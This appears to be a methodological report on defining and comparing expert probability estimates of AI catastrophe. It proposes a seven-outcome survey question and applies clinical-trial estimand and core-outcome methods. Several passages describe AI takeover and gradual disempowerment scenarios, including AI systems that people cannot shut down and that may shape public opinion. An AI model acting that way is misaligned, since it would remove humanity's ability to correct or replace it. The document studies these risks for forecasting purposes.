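Readers can apply their own weights only if a survey publishes a separate probability for each outcome, and they can safely add those probabilities up only if no future fits two outcomes at once. A good set of outcomes therefore has to meet several requirements:

- Every possible future fits exactly one outcome. Otherwise respondents will count some futures twice and leave others out.
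- A stranger could apply the thresholds without asking the designers what they meant. "More than 10% of humanity" passes this test, and "severe disempowerment" doesn't.
- Respondents judge severity and permanence separately.
- The outcome doesn't name its own cause, because a named cause can change the answer, as it seems to have done in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.
- The list is short enough for people to finish.

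### Where existing schemes fall short

Thresholds based on the share of humanity killed are the clearest outcomes to ask about. They overlap, since extinction also counts as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, but subtraction can separate them. A forecaster who gives 10% to the death of more than a tenth of humanity and 3% to extinction gives 7% to a disaster that kills more than a tenth but leaves survivors. However, death counts don't show whether humanity would recover or stay in control.

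*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endpoints. In biological extinction, no living *Homo sapiens* remains. In irreversible collapse, the survivors permanently lose the capacity for a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over its future, though people may remain numerous and prosperous.

These endpoints would not work as survey answers, and the paper doesn't offer them as such. They overlap, since extinction also ends human influence, and they don't cover every possible future. The paper sets no numerical threshold for collapse, and its 0-to-1 scale for human influence is only conceptual. All three are also permanent by definition, so a respondent can't report a severe loss of control without also judging it permanent.

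The paper is more useful for its accounting. It splits the probability of an existential outcome into two routes:

P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential, given catastrophe) + P(existential without catastrophe)

Suppose someone puts 10% on a catastrophe, thinks one in five such catastrophes would lead to a permanent endpoint, and puts 5% on humanity losing control for good without any catastrophe. Their total probability of a permanent endpoint is 2% + 5% = 7%. A survey that asked only about catastrophes and their aftermath would record 2%.

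*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the second route could work. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, the economy, culture and governments come to depend less on people, and voting and consumer choice lose their power. Because no single event marks the change, someone who expects it might still answer "no" when asked whether an AI takeover will occur by 2100. People might also get richer throughout, which would hide their loss of influence.

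*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume, openly or tacitly, that AI progress will continue without interruption. It also discusses a version in which AI slowly weakens political and economic systems, making them more likely to collapse. "Gradual" therefore describes how events unfold, and the outcomes can be very different.

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) tried to separate severity from permanence. They searched 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, 12 of them concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They plotted the 12 by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. But they used the same damage estimate for both, so each scenario has the same score on both axes. They considered this roughly right for their 12 scenarios. A single estimate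 couldn't represent a plague that kills half of humanity before the survivors rebuild, or a contented world under AI rule, which might show no economic damage. The team left disempowerment out of scope, and found no numerical definition of existential catastrophe in the literature.

### A proposed set of seven outcomes

The set below is this report's own proposal, and nobody has tested it. It combines the questions of whether a disaster has killed more than a tenth of humanity and who rules at the end of the century.

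| Who rules at the end of 2100 | No mass death | Mass death |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | AI rule | AI rule and mass death |
| A small group of people | Dictatorship | Dictatorship and mass death |
| Neither | None of these | Mass death only |

Extinction is the seventh outcome. The question could read:

> Think about the world on 31 December 2100. Divide 100% among the seven outcomes according to how likely you think each one is, whatever its cause. You may use decimals.
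>
> - Extinction: fewer than 5,000 humans are alive. If so, ignore the other descriptions.
> - Mass death: at some time after 2026, a disaster killed more than 10% of humanity within five years.
> - Dictatorship: a group of 1,000 people or fewer controls the armed forces and the laws in places where more than half of humanity lives, and nobody else has a working way to remove them.
> - AI rule: AI systems together have that control, and no person or institution has a working way to shut down or replace them. If a small group also appears to rule but could not replace the AI systems, count that as AI rule.

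The thresholds of 5,000 survivors and 10% of humanity come from existing forecasting questions, so answers to the survey could be compared with earlier answers to those questions. The other two thresholds, 1,000 rulers and half of humanity, are arbitrary, but someone who didn't write the survey could still apply them.

Follow-up questions would cover permanence and cause. For each of mass death, dictatorship and AI rule, respondents would give the probability that humanity recovers by the year 3000. For the five outcomes other than "none of these" and "AI rule", they would give the probability that AI was essential, meaning that AI systems, or people using them, carried out a step without which the outcome would not have happened. This test is narrower than the one in the 2023 study of sceptics and concerned experts, and would exclude a nuclear war that broke out because AI had shifted the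 balance of power. The last question would ask how much of the extinction probability is for a peaceful ending that humanity chose.

Here is how one person might answer the main question:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| None of these | 78% |
| Mass death only | 4% |
| Dictatorship | 5% |
| Dictatorship and mass death | 1% |
| AI rule | 6% |
| AI rule and mass death | 2% |
| Extinction | 4% |

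If this person also gives AI rule a 75% chance of lasting past 3000, readers can work out several versions of their p(doom):

- 4% for extinction
- 4% + 0.75 × 8% = 10% for extinction or lasting AI rule
- 4% + 1% + 2% + 4% = 11% for the death of more than a tenth of humanity, if extinction happens through a disaster
- 22% for any of the six bad outcomes

The probability of an AI takeover can only be narrowed to between 8% and 12%, because the set of outcomes doesn't separate extinction that follows a takeover from extinction that doesn't.

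The set has other gaps. "None of these" includes both a flourishing world and a pandemic that kills 400 million people. Researchers who study smaller disasters could divide "none of these" by number of deaths without changing the other six outcomes. An economic collapse spread over fifty years could also count as "none of these" if no five-year period crossed the 10% line. The set also doesn't record how survivors live, so AI rule could mean comfort or torment. Anyone who wants to weight the outcomes would need another question about well-being.

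### Four hard cases

| Future | Outcome in 2100 | What the follow-up questions add |
|---|---|---|
| A world dictatorship uses AI to watch everyone and faces no threat | Dictatorship | AI was essential, and recovery by 3000 is unlikely |
| A war in 2060 kills 60% of humanity, and the survivors need 300 years to rebuild | Mass death only | Humanity recovers by 3000 |
| AI systems govern peacefully, and people welcome it | AI rule if nobody could replace them, otherwise none of these | How likely people are to regain control |
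| Humanity chooses to have no more children and leaves the world to artificial successors | Extinction | The ending was peaceful and chosen |

A dictatorship is an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition if nobody can ever overthrow it, but it isn't an AI takeover, since people give the orders. It becomes an AI takeover if the rulers come to depend on AI systems they can't replace.

For the war, the answer depends on the cut-off year. If the cut-off were 2200 instead of 3000, the same future would count as one without recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a collapse can last for centuries and still be recoverable, which favours the later date. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could reasonably object that, for them, 300 years is effectively permanent. A survey with room for one more question could ask about both years.

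A benevolent AI government belongs in the same category as a brutal one, though many people will dislike this. A classification that depended on public approval would be easy to game, because the AI systems might be shaping public opinion. The weight given to the outcome should reflect how good that future would be. The harder problem is that if people are content and never try to replace the systems, nobody knows whether they could. Regular tests, in which a human institution switches a system off and runs things without it for a while, would provide some evidence.

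Successors to humanity are the most contested case. Sienicki and Sienicki treat biological extinction as existential only on the assumption that it ends humanity's prospects, and say an assessment that allows for successors would need a different classification. If a survey counts only human beings, its designers don't have to decide whether successors' lives have value. Experts find even a milder form of that question difficult. Saeri and colleagues included harm to AI systems among their 24 risks, but none of their ten kinds of harm covered it, and experts struggled to adapt the human rights scale to it.

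### What can stand in for permanence

Extinction is the only one of the seven outcomes whose permanence is apparent at once. At the end of 2100, people will be able to count a disaster's survivors, but they won't know whether a dictatorship will fall in 2400. For the other six outcomes, Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Showing that it is impossible requires evidence about what would keep preventing it.

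How long a situation has lasted is a weak proxy for whether it is permanent. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has a 78% chance of surviving for 25 years, but about a one-in-8,500 chance of surviving for 900. If it survived the first 25 years, it would look much the same as a regime that could never fall.

Evidence about the means of recovery is more informative. After mass deaths, observers could check whether the survivors still have technical knowledge, working institutions and the capacity to rebuild. Under a dictatorship, they could look for armed forces or countries outside its control. Under AI rule, they could find out when a human institution last overruled the AI systems.

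A slow loss of human influence might show up in economic statistics. Kulveit and colleagues give figures for labour's share of income and for consumer spending, and either could serve as a proxy. Shares are better proxies than levels, since people's incomes can rise while their share falls. But a falling labour share could also mean that citizens live on dividends from AI companies they firmly control, so interpreting it would also require evidence about who can overrule whom.

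Forecasters could predict these proxies for 2035 or 2050, and researchers could score the predictions. The answers about the year 3000 would remain opinions, and researchers should publish them as opinions.

### Stating the whole question

Two surveys that ask about the same outcomes can still measure different things if they differ in whom they ask, what they tell people to assume or how they summarise the answers. Drug regulators had a similar problem with trials. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), an international guideline known as E9(R1), tells researchers to write down an estimand before they design a trial. An estimand is an exact statement of the quantity they want to estimate, and it specifies the patients, treatments, outcome and summary statistic.

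Researchers must also say how they will handle "intercurrent events", which occur after treatment starts and affect what the outcome means or whether it exists. For example, a patient may switch drugs or die. *Incorporating estimands into meta-analyses of clinical trials* (2025) counts the handling of these events as a fifth attribute of the estimand, while *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) argues that the guideline intended only four. For a survey, listing these events separately is clearer.

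A survey estimates what people believe, and no patient receives a treatment, so the treatment becomes whatever condition respondents are told to assume. For the probability of AI rule, the estimand could be:

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Population | Everyone who published at six leading AI venues in 2026 |
| Outcome | AI rule on 31 December 2100, with or without mass death |
| Condition | None; respondents allow for whatever policies they expect |
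| Intervening events | If people survive another disaster, later AI rule still counts; if another disaster causes extinction first, the answer is "no AI rule" |
| Summary measure | Median, with the mean and the share answering 10% or more |

The population is everyone the survey is meant to describe, including those who don't reply. ICH treats missing answers as a problem for the analysis, separate from the definition of the question.

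Conditions in survey questions need careful wording. ICH warns that "if the patient does not take additional medication" is ambiguous, because the medication might be unavailable or the patient might not need it. "If governments do not intervene" is ambiguous in the same way, because governments might be unable to act, or AI might be going so well that they have no reason to. Respondents who read it the second way should give a much lower probability of disaster.

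The treatment of other disasters can also change the answer. Suppose a respondent puts 10% on a nuclear war, unrelated to AI, that kills everyone before AI systems could take control. If no such war occurs, they put AI rule at 20%. Three of ICH's strategies give three results:

| Strategy | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "While alive": count AI rule only if it comes before the war | 0.9 × 20% | 18% |
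| Hypothetical: assume that the war doesn't happen | 20% | 20% |
| Composite: count the war as a bad outcome too | 18% + 10% | 28% |

In a fourth strategy, called "treatment policy", researchers ignore the event and use whatever outcome follows. ICH says this generally can't be used for death, because a dead patient has no later measurements. It can't be used for a war that kills everyone, for the same reason. It can be used for a war with survivors, because AI systems could still take control in 2090. The proposed set would record that future as both AI rule and mass death. The fifth strategy restricts the analysis to the kind of patient who would, or would not, experience the event. It has no obvious counterpart here, because there is only one humanity.

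The best main estimate is 18%, because it is the probability of something that may actually happen and can be added to the probabilities of the other outcomes to total 100%. The war's 10% is counted under extinction, and the answer to the follow-up question shows that AI was not essential. The hypothetical 20% is more useful to someone who studies only how dangerous AI systems are, but it should be labeled separately.

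### How medicine agrees on outcomes

Survey teams have little reason to adopt another team's definitions. Medical researchers face the same problem, and they address it by developing core outcome sets, which are agreed lists of outcomes that every trial for a condition should measure, along with any others the researchers choose.

*The COMET Handbook* (Williamson, Altman and colleagues, 2017), the guide from an initiative that promotes such sets, shows why they are needed. It cites a review of cancer trials in which more than 25,000 outcomes appeared only once or twice, and a survey of 10,000 schizophrenia trials, which together used 2,194 different measurement scales.

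*Core outcome sets are valuable, but methodological evidence can improve robustness* (Beune, Ganzevoort and Gordijn, 2020) summarises the usual procedure. Researchers first review the literature to make a long list of outcomes. Participants then rate the outcomes in a Delphi survey, usually over two or three rounds. Finally, a meeting settles which outcomes to measure, and the group decides how to measure them afterwards.

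The choice of outcomes can depend on who takes part in making it. Rheumatologists had been agreeing on outcomes for a decade before a 2002 workshop on patients' views identified fatigue as a major outcome of rheumatoid arthritis. A panel on gout had 26 rheumatologists and three people from industry, so a simple count of votes would have reflected the doctors' opinions. Williamson and colleagues recommend separate panels where groups are likely to disagree. But if an outcome is included only when every panel considers it essential, one group's top priority may be left out, and the set may be too long to use if one panel's support is enough.

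For AI, the long list of outcomes could come from existing surveys, polls and papers. Separate panels of AI researchers, forecasters, officials and members of the public could then rate each outcome.

Agreeing on a set of outcomes doesn't guarantee that researchers will use it. Hughes, Clarke and Williamson (2021), in *A systematic review finds Core Outcome Set uptake varies widely*, looked for studies of the uptake of 337 sets and found them for only 17. The share of trials that measured a full set ranged from 0% for gout to 82% for rheumatoid arthritis. Even a short set can have low uptake, as only 3% of trials measured one with a single outcome.

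Matvienko-Sikar, Avery and colleagues (2022), in *Use of core outcome sets was low in clinical trials*, examined 95 trials in five leading medical journals. None reported using a full core outcome set, although relevant sets existed for at least 31 of the trials. Of the 31 trial authors who replied to the team's survey, 68% named researchers' own preferences as a barrier to using them. AI survey teams probably also have strong preferences about which outcomes to ask about.

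Regulators may have contributed to the success with rheumatoid arthritis. *Assessing the impact of a research funder's recommendation* notes that uptake rose after the FDA endorsed the set in 1996 and its European counterpart did so in 1998. This doesn't prove that the endorsements caused the rise, because rheumatologists were also unusually well organised. By contrast, *Assessing the uptake of the core outcome set* (2025) reports that uptake of a set for coronary artery disease, published in 2015, has stayed low with no significant change.

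A standard set of outcomes should be easier to adopt in AI surveys than in medicine, because a few organisations run most of the large, repeated AI surveys. If AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute agreed on a set, much of the best-known expert data would share definitions. Funders could also require grantees to use the set.

### What a change of question would cost

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI has asked about an "extremely bad" long run since 2016. If the next round replaced that question, researchers couldn't tell whether a different number came from new opinions or new wording. Giving the old question to a random half of respondents and the new one to the other half, for at least one round, would solve this problem. Any difference between the halves beyond chance would be due to the wording.

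This comparison works only in large surveys. If half of respondents give a probability of at least 10%, the difference in that share between two groups of 1,000 has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a gap of 5 points would be detectable. With two groups of 30, roughly what the February 2026 summit could have provided, the standard error is about 13 points, and only a very large gap would be detectable.

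The new questions also take more work to answer, since a complete response to the proposed set has 16 numbers, seven for the outcomes and nine for the follow-ups. To reduce the work, the survey could ask everyone the main question and give each follow-up to a random third of respondents. Williamson and colleagues recommend pilot interviews in which people think aloud as they answer. Such interviews might have revealed, before the summit, that attendees understood "permanent human disempowerment" in at least four ways.

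Listing six bad outcomes separately may also raise the total probability people give them, as support theory predicts. A respondent with no firm view might spread the 100% evenly over the seven choices, which would put 14% on each and 86% on the six bad outcomes. To measure this effect, the survey could offer a third random group only two choices, "none of these" and "any of the six", with the same definitions. If the bad outcomes total 25% in the long version and 15% in the short one, the list accounts for about 10 points, but the comparison doesn't show which total is closer to the truth.

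The order of the outcomes may also matter. Researchers developing a core outcome set for oesophageal cancer surgery randomly varied whether clinical or patient-reported outcomes came first. The order appeared to affect both how many people responded and how they rated the outcomes. An AI survey could list extinction first for half of its respondents and "none of these" first for the other half.

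## Which comparisons between published estimates hold up?

Until surveys cover the same outcomes, readers have to compare answers to different questions. Some of these comparisons hold up because the rules of probability limit which pairs of answers one person can consistently give.

### Limits on one person's answers

An event cannot be more probable than a broader event that includes it, so a person who puts 4% on AI causing human extinction must, to be consistent, put at least 4% on AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

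A later deadline can't lower the probability that an event happens by then, so anyone's figure for extinction by 2100 must be at least as high as their figure for 2050. This doesn't apply to the state of the world on a particular date. Someone could put 10% on AI systems being in control at the end of 2060 and only 6% at the end of 2100, because people might regain control in between.

Conditional estimates need one more step. If A is the disaster and C is the condition, then

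P(A) = P(C) × P(A given C) + P(not C) × P(A given not C)

The last term can't be negative, so the unconditional probability is at least P(C) × P(A given C). Suppose a person thinks there is a 40% chance that AI companies face no outside intervention, and a 70% chance of a disaster in that case. Their overall probability of disaster is then at least 28% and at most 88%, the upper limit applying only if they think a disaster is certain in the other 60% of cases.

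After the talk at Kestin and Soares's Harvard event, the audience's median estimate was 70%, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. AI researchers' median for the same outcome without that assumption was 5%. One person could give both estimates only by putting the chance of unimpeded development at about 7% or less (5 ÷ 70). Probably few people think it that unlikely, so the assumption alone doesn't explain the gap.

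### Groups of people

These limits also apply to the medians when the same people answer both questions. If everyone gives B at least as high a probability as A, the median for B can't be lower than the median for A.

This limit does not apply when different people answer. In 2023, the group of concerned experts gave a median probability of 20% to AI causing extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave 2.13% to AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by then, which almost any extinction or collapse would involve. The two groups disagree about AI, but neither made a logical mistake.

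Different definitions can't explain that disagreement, because the concerned group gave the higher probability to the narrower event. If both groups had answered the same question, broad or narrow, the gap should have been at least as large. But when the higher estimate is for the broader event, the two groups may agree completely.

### Medians do not add

Suppose three people estimate the probability of extinction and of disempowerment without extinction:

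| | Extinction | Disempowerment | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Second person | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Third person | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| **Median** | **1%** | **1%** | **10%** |
| **Mean** | **3.7%** | **3.7%** | **7.3%** |

Adding the two medians gives 2%, a fifth of the real median for "either". If the first two people had answered 90% instead of 10%, the separate medians would still be 1% each, but the median for "either" would be 90%. From the separate medians, a reader can therefore conclude only that the median for "either" is at least as high as the larger of the two.

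Adding medians can also give too high a total. If the first person answers 5% and 0%, the second 0% and 5%, and the third 5% and 5%, the medians add up to 10%, but the median for "either" is 5%. Means do add up, apart from rounding, as the table shows.

For the same reason, one median can't be subtracted from another. Assuming rapid progress, the median forecast among the 2026 panel's experts was 15% for a global catastrophe from any cause and 10% for one from AI, but the median for all other causes isn't necessarily 5%.

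### Eight pairs of estimates

In the table below, "comparable" means the questions are close enough for a gap between two figures to reflect a difference of opinion. "Bounded" means one figure limits what a consistent person could give for the other. All figures are medians except Hubinger's and those from the Delphi study, which are means.

| Pair | Outcome | Horizon | Condition | Respondents | Verdict |
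|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023: 5% each time | Same ("extremely bad") | Same (none) | Same (machines can do every task) | Authors at two venues, then six | Comparable |
| AI researchers, 5%; tournament's AI experts, 3% | Extinction or severe disempowerment; extinction only | 2123; 2100 | None | 655 authors; about 30 experts | Bounded |
| Tournament's AI experts, 12%; 2026 panel's experts, 2% or 10% | Same (over 10% of humanity dead) | Same (2100) | None; slow or rapid progress | AI experts; a broader panel | Bounded |
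| 2026 panel's harm event, 62%; Delphi study's catastrophic level, up to 21.5% | Overlapping | 2050; 2030 | None; no added protections | Two different expert groups | Not comparable |
| February 2026 summit, 25%; AI researchers, 5% | Nearly the same, but from any cause; from AI | 2100; 2123 | None | Existential-risk specialists; AI authors | Roughly comparable |
| Hubinger, over 10%; AI researchers, 5% | All humans killed; extinction or severe disempowerment | 2036; none | None | One person; 1,321 authors | Bounded |
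| Hubinger, over 10%; 2026 panel's experts, 5% | All humans killed; over 10% of humanity dead | 2036; 2050 | None; rapid progress | One person; an expert panel | Bounded |
| Harvard audience, 70%; AI researchers, 5% | Same | Same (none) | Companies largely unimpeded; none | People who chose to attend; AI authors | Bounded |

The researchers' answers from different survey rounds are the easiest to compare, because the wording of the questions has barely changed. The 2023 round added four publication venues, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two.

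Opinion changed between 2022 and 2023 even though the median stayed at 5%. The share of respondents who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. If that share had instead risen by slightly more than two points, the median would have jumped to about 10%. The median is therefore a poor guide to trends here, and it is better to look at the mean or the share as well.

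The combined forecast put a 50% chance on machines that can do every task being feasible by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, so respondents may also have pictured a different world under the condition each time.

#### The tournament, the researchers and the 2026 panel

The tournament's 3% and the researchers' 5% could reflect the same opinions, because the researchers' question covered more outcomes and about 23 more years, so its answer should be higher. The tournament's figure is also imprecise. Grace and colleagues give it a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10%, so even with identical questions nobody could tell which group was more worried. The tournament's experts also had months to write and debate their reasons, while AI Impacts says its survey takes 15 minutes.

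If every expert on the 2026 panel thinks that faster progress brings at least as much risk as slower progress, each expert's overall probability lies between their answers for slow and rapid progress. The panel's overall median then lies between the slow figure of 2% and the rapid figure of 10%. The tournament's 12% is just above that range.

The two groups have different members, and with only about 30 AI experts in the tournament, a difference of two percentage points could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that experts have become less worried since 2022. The range does rule out an increase to, say, 25% among the panel's typical experts.

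Panellists have also forecast when a rapid-progress scenario might arrive, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. If the scenarios match, the institute could combine the two sets of answers person by person into an overall figure.

#### The harm event and the Delphi study

The panel's forecasts imply roughly a 16% chance by 2031 of an AI event that causes 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The Delphi experts gave a mean probability of 21.5% to "catastrophic" harm by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone. They appear to have given a higher probability to a much worse event, and if so, the two groups really disagree.

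But the Delphi category includes intangible harms, such as a worldwide loss of privacy, that fall outside the panel's event. MIT FutureTech also reported means and told the experts to assume no added protections. If the Delphi study had included a separate probability for deaths and financial losses, those harms would fall almost entirely within the panel's event, and the comparison would be informative.

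#### The summit and the researchers

The summit's 25% covers extinction from any cause, but that explains little of the gap with the researchers' 5%. In the 2022 tournament, the experts as a group put extinction from any cause at 6%. Even if adding other causes doubled the researchers' figure to 10%, most of the gap would remain.

The two surveys were also more than two years apart, and AI improved a great deal in between. But people working on AI risk already gave medians of 20% and 30% in 2021, though for a vaguer outcome, so the timing probably isn't the main explanation for the gap either. The comparison is good evidence that existential-risk specialists and AI researchers disagree, but not of which group is right or that the risk has risen fivefold.

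#### Hubinger's figure

Hubinger's event is so narrow that his probabilities for many broader events must be at least as high, including his probability that AI ever causes extinction or severe disempowerment. The median researcher gave that outcome 5%, so the two disagree however one adjusts the definitions. But Hubinger isn't an outlier, since 47% of the researchers who answered this question gave at least 10%. Some of them may have had much later dates in mind.

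Hubinger must put more than 10% on AI killing over a tenth of humanity by 2050. The panel's median expert put this at 5%, even assuming rapid progress. Hubinger's estimate is unconditional, meaning it averages over every speed of progress he considers possible, so his probability must exceed 10% for at least one of those speeds. The whole gap therefore can't be explained by him expecting faster progress.

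Comparing Hubinger's figure with the summit's 25% is much less informative, because the summit question is broader and he could have answered it with 15% or 80%.

### Do the numbers carry any information?

These verdicts assume that people's answers measure something. In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that probabilities of extinction from AI are little more than guesses, and that governments shouldn't use them (AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*).

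They argue that forecasters can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases or with a theory. Car insurers, for example, have accident records. For asteroids, scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. People have compared extinction from AI with the extinction of animal species and with the industrial revolution, but neither comparison shows whether humans would lose control of a superintelligent system. Deaths that AI has already caused don't help much either. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend based on these deaths would probably give a very low probability, but it would describe current technology.

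Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't make up for the lack of a theory, because you can't tell from a track record whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. Telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and a trillion with another.

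Those numbers depend heavily on the set-up, in which the two forecasters predict different events and only one event in a hundred has a probability below 1%. If both answered the same questions, and all the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0% and 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough with the first rule. Researchers could therefore test people's skill at predicting rare events. But no test is available for the harder problem of whether skill at predicting floods and plane crashes carries over to predicting what superintelligent machines would do.

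#### Objections from people who take the risk seriously

Some critics of p(doom) think the danger is real. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the concept "badly misleading" because the outcome depends on choices people can still make. He was frustrated to hear employees of AI companies quote their probabilities as if their own decisions made no difference.

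*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a similar complaint from Eliezer Yudkowsky. He wants probabilities that depend on what people do, and he warns that two people with the same number may have "wildly different models" of what will happen. He also says that most people lack the training to express such a number meaningfully, and that people now use it like an astrological sign. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

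That question is also unclear. One commenter asked whose policy Yudkowsky meant, since it could be a treaty, a national law or the decisions of a few laboratories. Another defended asking for the probability of an AI takeover, arguing that numbers let people check whether a person's views are consistent. That commenter objected to p(doom) mainly because it mixes up takeover, extinction and the loss of all future value.

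Yudkowsky's point about different models is a good reason not to treat equal numbers as agreement. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, puts it in mathematical form. He suggests splitting an estimate into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, which together add up to 1. A probability of 25% could come from

- 0.25, 0.75 and 0, for someone who claims to know the odds, or
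- 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, for someone who has almost no evidence either way.

Both people assign a quarter of their total certainty to catastrophe, but the first thinks a catastrophe is mostly implausible, while the second can hardly rule anything out. A policymaker might respond to the first by preparing for a known risk and to the second by funding research. Separating certainty from ignorance still requires a definition of catastrophe, because people have to know which catastrophe they are certain or ignorant about.

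#### Critics of the surveys

Some researchers object to the survey questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading it. He thought many questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction, and he doubted that most respondents had done a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it because the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

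Van Erven's complaint is fair but has no easy remedy. When the survey named loss of control as the cause, the median estimate doubled, even though the event was narrower. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply. That would matter less than it seems, because Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on estimates of an extremely bad outcome.

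*Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) calls Hubinger's estimate "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that averaging many hunches produces only another hunch. Shendruk is right that nobody has measured the risk, but her article also shows why definitions matter. It changes Hubinger's "next decade" to "by 2030". It also defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction, then lists Amodei's 10–25%, which he gave for a broader outcome.

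#### The survey authors' reply

AI Impacts accepts that its figures are rough and that experts' forecasts are often inconsistent, but it gives two reasons for collecting them. First, the survey disproves the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Second, policymakers have to act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people may be better than unstated assumptions.

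The first reason is stronger because a survey can show what researchers believe even if their beliefs about the future are badly wrong. The second requires their guesses to be better than chance, which nobody can check for extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such forecasts only for use in public policy, not as academic work, so the two sides disagree less than they first appear to.

AI Impacts also argues against the worry that people write "5%" when they mean something tiny. It argues that someone who believed the risk was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, and that respondents who had thought a lot about advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. The college graduates who switched from 5% to tiny odds are some evidence against the first argument. AI Impacts replies that, to its knowledge, only one study has found such an effect, and that the odds may be the less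 reliable answers.

I think the objections rule out treating any of these medians as a measurement of the risk. They weaken comparisons much less, because most comparisons concern what people believe. Hubinger and the panel's median expert can really disagree even if neither has good evidence.

### A checklist for new figures

A 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology on AI and national security is a useful test case. It reports that 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of AI causing a catastrophe, described as one that kills at least 10 million people. A reader who meets a figure like this can ask:

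- Is it a probability or a share of people? The 40% is a share. Since fewer than half of the respondents gave at least 5%, their median must be below 5%.
- What is the smallest event that would count? Ten million deaths is 200,000 times the death threshold for the 2026 panel's harm event, but only about an eightieth of the threshold for its global catastrophe.
- By what date, and assuming what? If a news report leaves out either, look up the original question before comparing the figure with anything.
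- Who answered, and how did they give their answers? A number that someone typed in isn't equivalent to a range that they picked from a list.
- Does another estimate cover a broader or narrower event? A higher number for the narrower event suggests real disagreement. A higher number for the broader one doesn't.
- Could wording explain the gap? A twofold difference between differently worded questions is weak evidence of disagreement. For estimates far below 1%, check whether people answered in percentages or odds.
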